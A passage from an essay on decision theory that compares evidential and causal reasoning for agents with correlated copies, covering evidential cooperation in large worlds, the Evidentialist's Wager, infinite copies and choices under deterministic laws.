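$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(A)=\sum_o P(o\mid A)\,U(o)$$

On causal decision theory, it uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about:

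$$EU_{\text{causal}}(A)=\sum_o P(A\Rightarrow o)\,U(o)$$

where *A* ⇒ *o* means "if the agent were to do *A*, *o* would happen".

For a causal theorist, the agent can't change the copy's choice. The agent may not know what that choice is, but gives it the same probability whichever act it is considering. An evidential theorist treats the agent's opening its own gate as conclusive evidence that the copy's gate opens too, so the agent should count whatever good or harm the copy does by opening that gate.

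Functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential theory here. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and has the agent ask which output would have the best results. Both programs compute the same function, so the agent has to consider both dams.

### When copies change the answer

Suppose an agent can help people nearby. Helping takes 3 units of welfare from the agent's own site and gives 1 unit to others there. An agent on its own should refuse, because the net result is −2. Suppose instead that it has ten exact copies at ten other sites, each with the same choice. An evidential reasoner expects all eleven to act alike, so it values helping at 11 × (−2) = −22 and should still refuse.

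The result can be different if each act of helping instead gives 1 unit to each of the ten other sites.

| Who benefits from each act | Whose welfare the agent counts | Causal value of helping | Evidential value of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others at the same site, by 1 | Everyone's | −2 | −22 |
| The ten other sites, by 1 each | Everyone's | +7 | +77 |
| The ten other sites, by 1 each | Its own site's | −3 | +7 |

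The two theories disagree only in the last row. When the agent counts everyone equally, the copies multiply the losses and gains by the same number, so they can't turn a bad act into a good one. When it counts only its own site, the copies' help adds 10 units, and the agent ignores what the copies lose by helping. Partial concern for the other sites can produce the same disagreement. A causal reasoner refuses if it counts their welfare at less than 0.3 of its own site's, while an evidential reasoner helps. Correlation can also change the answer when similar agents face different losses and gains.

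This holds for agents that add up value. Copies can matter more to a risk-averse agent, such as the one with square-root utility that preferred a sure gain of 10 to a 50 percent chance of 25. Suppose it has two copies facing the same choice, each gamble depends on a separate coin toss, and no other value exists. If all three gamble, expected utility is about 5.61, compared with 5.48 if all three take the sure gain, because the separate tosses partly even out. An evidential reasoner therefore gambles. Wilkinson's *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022) argues that on plausible empirical assumptions, evidential theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions.

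### Cooperation across a large universe

In the last two rows of the table, something has to carry the benefit from one site to another, which is easy on Earth. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think alike each send in a C or a D without consulting the others. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives its sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and only $5 if everyone sends D. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should send C, and called this superrationality. When he tried a version on friends and colleagues, fourteen of the twenty sent D.

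An agent in a galaxy we cannot reach may still care about what happens here. Oesterheld imagines an agent that wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a world with very little of it. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or create a flourishing society worth 100 units to distant agents who value art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also gives diminishing returns as a reason agents with different goals could gain from such an exchange.

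Suppose there are *n* agents whose choices are perfectly correlated. Each can produce *a* units of value by its own standards, or *b* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all choose to help, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one act, so it expects to receive

$$n\times\frac{k}{n}\times b = kb$$

Helping is better if *kb* is greater than *a*. The number of agents cancels out. In the eleven-site example, *k* is 10, *b* is 1 and *a* is 3, so an agent that counts only its own site should help.

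Real agents are not exact copies, and Oesterheld thinks weak correlations could be enough because there are so many agents. If helping makes each of a billion others 1 percent more likely to help, the agent can expect ten million more helpers. But it may be more strongly correlated with agents who share its values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds this plausible. Suppose that by compromising, the agent makes those who share its values more likely to compromise by *r*, and an equal number of agents with other values more likely to by *s*. Its own values lose *ra* for each of the former and gain *sb* for each of the latter, where *b* is now the average benefit to its values. Compromise is worthwhile only if

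$$\frac{b}{a}>\frac{r}{s}$$

If the agent is ten times as strongly correlated with agents who share its values as with those who don't, compromise has to be more than ten times as productive to be worthwhile. Adding more agents of both kinds makes no difference.

The correlation also depends on the player not knowing what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reliably tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will send D. Sending C then gives the player no further evidence that the others will cooperate. People on Earth often know a lot about what others will do, which is one reason Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters here. But nobody on Earth will ever learn what agents in the unreachable galaxy choose tonight.

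### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists accept that an exact copy will do whatever the agent does, but they deny that this is a reason to help. Whether or not each copy helps, the agent's own site is 3 units better off if the agent refuses. In their view, helping only to get good news about the copies is like skipping the doctor to avoid bad news.

Oesterheld discusses a case in which people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die of an abscess, and 99 percent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum is a sign of a higher risk of death, because chewers probably have the gene, but avoiding gum would increase the risk.

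An evidential theorist can reply that the gene probably works by making people crave gum. If someone already knows whether they have the craving, and decides after reading these statistics, they learn little about their genes from the decision. The gene case also differs from the case of copies, because copies reach their decisions by the same reasoning.

Evidential theorists often argue that their way of deciding leads to better outcomes. In the last row of the table, evidential reasoners with ten copies each end up with 7 units, while causal reasoners end up with none. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average, and describes a series of choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse. Experiments can't settle the dispute either. As Oesterheld acknowledges, if an agent and its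 copies all help, a causal theorist can say that the copies would have helped anyway.

Causal theorists have a reason to cooperate with copies that don't exist yet. A machine that expects to be copied tonight can commit itself to helping, and the copies will inherit the commitment. This gives designers a causal reason to build machines that cooperate with their future copies, but not with copies already running in another galaxy.

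### The Evidentialist's Wager

An agent might be unsure which side is right. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that in a large world, even a small credence in evidential theory can determine what an altruistic agent should do.

In their main example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. The agent can take only B or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put ten doses in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal theorist calculates that taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only B. An evidential theorist calculates that taking only B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8.

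Suppose the agent gives evidential theory a credence of just 1 percent, and weights each theory's stakes by its credence in that theory. With no correlated agents, it compares 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and takes both boxes. Now suppose *N* other agents face the same choice, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to take only B if this agent does. The stakes rise on evidential theory but not on causal theory. The agent should take only B if

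$$0.01\times8.8\times(1+0.01N)>0.99$$

which is true when *N* is more than 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, since by one estimate 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future.

The extra agents don't change what a convinced causal or evidential theorist would do here. They only increase how much is at stake according to evidential theory, which matters to an agent that is unsure which theory is right. If the theories agree, as in the first row of the table, that agent has no reason to hedge.

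Correlation can also lower the stakes. In another case, an evil twin faces a similar choice and gives money to an anti-charity, where each dollar undoes the good of a dollar given to charity. The twin's amounts are half the agent's, so for an evidential theorist, the advantage of taking one box falls from $9,600 to $4,800. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because anyone with one correlated twin probably has a great many others. If most correlated agents tended to do the opposite of what the agent does, an evidential theorist might take both boxes, but the stakes would still be high. Oesterheld points out that such opposition is limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

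The wager depends on the idea that an agent should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this by imagining a book from the year 10,000 that costs $5 and proves which theory is correct. With lives at stake, not reading it seems reckless. But a causal theorist would do better to skip the book and take both boxes, and an evidential theorist would do better to skip it and take only B. Buying the book is reasonable only if there is some sense in which an agent ought to take its uncertainty about the theories into account.

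To hedge between decision theories, an agent needs a rule for weighing them. It could be unsure which rule to use, and would then need another rule for weighing the candidates, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. An agent could instead reject hedging and follow the theory it finds most likely, in which case a 1 percent credence in evidential decision theory would make no difference.

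### Infinitely many copies

If the universe is infinite and every physically possible arrangement of matter recurs, the agent has infinitely many exact copies. These copies save infinitely many people whether they all take only B or all take both boxes. An evidential theorist therefore faces infinitarian paralysis even if each agent can affect only a finite region.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the wager still works on one account of infinite value, which compares acts within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. An act is better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the region grows, it includes more copies, so the evidential stakes rise without limit while the causal stakes stay at one life. Any credence in evidential theory above zero is then enough for the wager to work. Someone who objects to letting tiny chances of huge rewards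 decide what to do has the same reason to object here.

This account also makes people's locations matter. Suppose some distant agents tend to do the opposite of what this agent does. If the people those agents save were closer to the agent than the people its copies save, the account could favour taking both boxes, although everyone's welfare would be the same as before. Adding up the differences person by person would avoid this, but can leave the acts unranked when there are infinitely many gains and losses.

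### What copies do to the matter around them

Two electrons may move in the same way in the same field, but neither deliberates about what to do. An agent's decision is therefore not evidence about what electrons do in the way that it is evidence about a copy's decision.

The copies do move electrons, however. If the agent at the dam has ten exact copies, there are eleven reservoirs and eleven villages. In the earlier example with odds of 50.1 to 49.9, the expected benefit to one reservoir's electrons was 600 units, and the value of saving the village was 300. For an evidential reasoner, these figures become 6,600 and 3,300, so the ratio stays the same.

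The ratio would change if similar agents controlled reservoirs with no villages below them. Suppose opening the gate has an expected benefit of 1 unit for the electrons in each reservoir, which would never justify flooding a village. If the agent's decision to act on its guess about electrons were strong evidence that a million such agents would do the same, the expected benefit would be close to a million units. But all of the agents would be relying on the same guess, so they would all make the same mistake if it were wrong.

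Correlation could also lead an agent to care about matter indirectly. Oesterheld recommends that cooperating agents all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Electrons can't cooperate, so they aren't part of this arrangement, but some of the distant agents may care about what electrons experience. An agent whose own utility function gives that experience no weight would then have a reason to protect it, though it would still have to find out what is good for an electron. Protecting that experience would be evidence that those distant agents are promoting the agent's values in return.

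### Acts as evidence about the past

If the laws of nature are deterministic, then those laws and the exact state of the world at any time together settle everything that happens later. An agent's choice is then evidence about the distant past. Ahmed (2014) uses such cases against causal decision theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Elga (2021) gives a variant in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. In it, *D* is the claim that certain deterministic laws are true, and *H* is the claim that those laws and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together imply that the agent will raise its hand now.

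Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if *H* is true and 1 unit if it keeps its hand down. A causal theorist argues that nothing can change what happened in 1900, so the agent should keep its hand down and take the extra unit. But if the agent is 90 percent confident in *D* whichever act it performs, an evidential theorist calculates an expected utility of at least 9 for raising its hand and at most 2 for keeping it down.

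Now suppose the agent only has to bet on whether *D* is true. It seems obvious that an agent 90 percent confident in *D* should bet on it. But causal theorists can't treat both the past and the laws as independent of the choice. If the agent raises its hand, *D* can be true only if *H* is, so *P(D)* ≤ *P(H)*. If it keeps its hand down, *D* can be true only if *H* is false, so *P(D)* ≤ 1 − *P(H)*. When both probabilities are the same for either act, adding these gives

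$$2P(D)\le 1$$

So the agent could never be more than 50 percent confident in *D*. Elga proves that no theory can give both the causal theorist's answer in the first case and the obvious answer in the second if it values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it.

Causal theorists have proposed several repairs. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests using impossible worlds to describe what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* tentatively favours the view that there is no fact about what an agent should do in either case.

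If evidential theorists are right and the laws are deterministic, opening the floodgate tonight is evidence about the state of the world in 1350. The agent learns almost nothing from it about events that people recorded, since it already has the records. It learns mostly about the fine arrangement of particles. Few people would care about that, but a panpsychist might, because a different arrangement could involve different experiences.

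The agent has no idea whether opening the gate is good or bad news about those experiences, and it may be neither. Suppose someone rolls a million fair dice and reports only whether the total is odd or even. The report depends on every die, but the expected total is 3.5 million either way. If the agent's choice depends on past particles in a similarly intricate way, learning its choice would hardly change how much it should expect them to have suffered. With so many particles, though, even a tiny difference could matter to a maximiser that counts their experiences.
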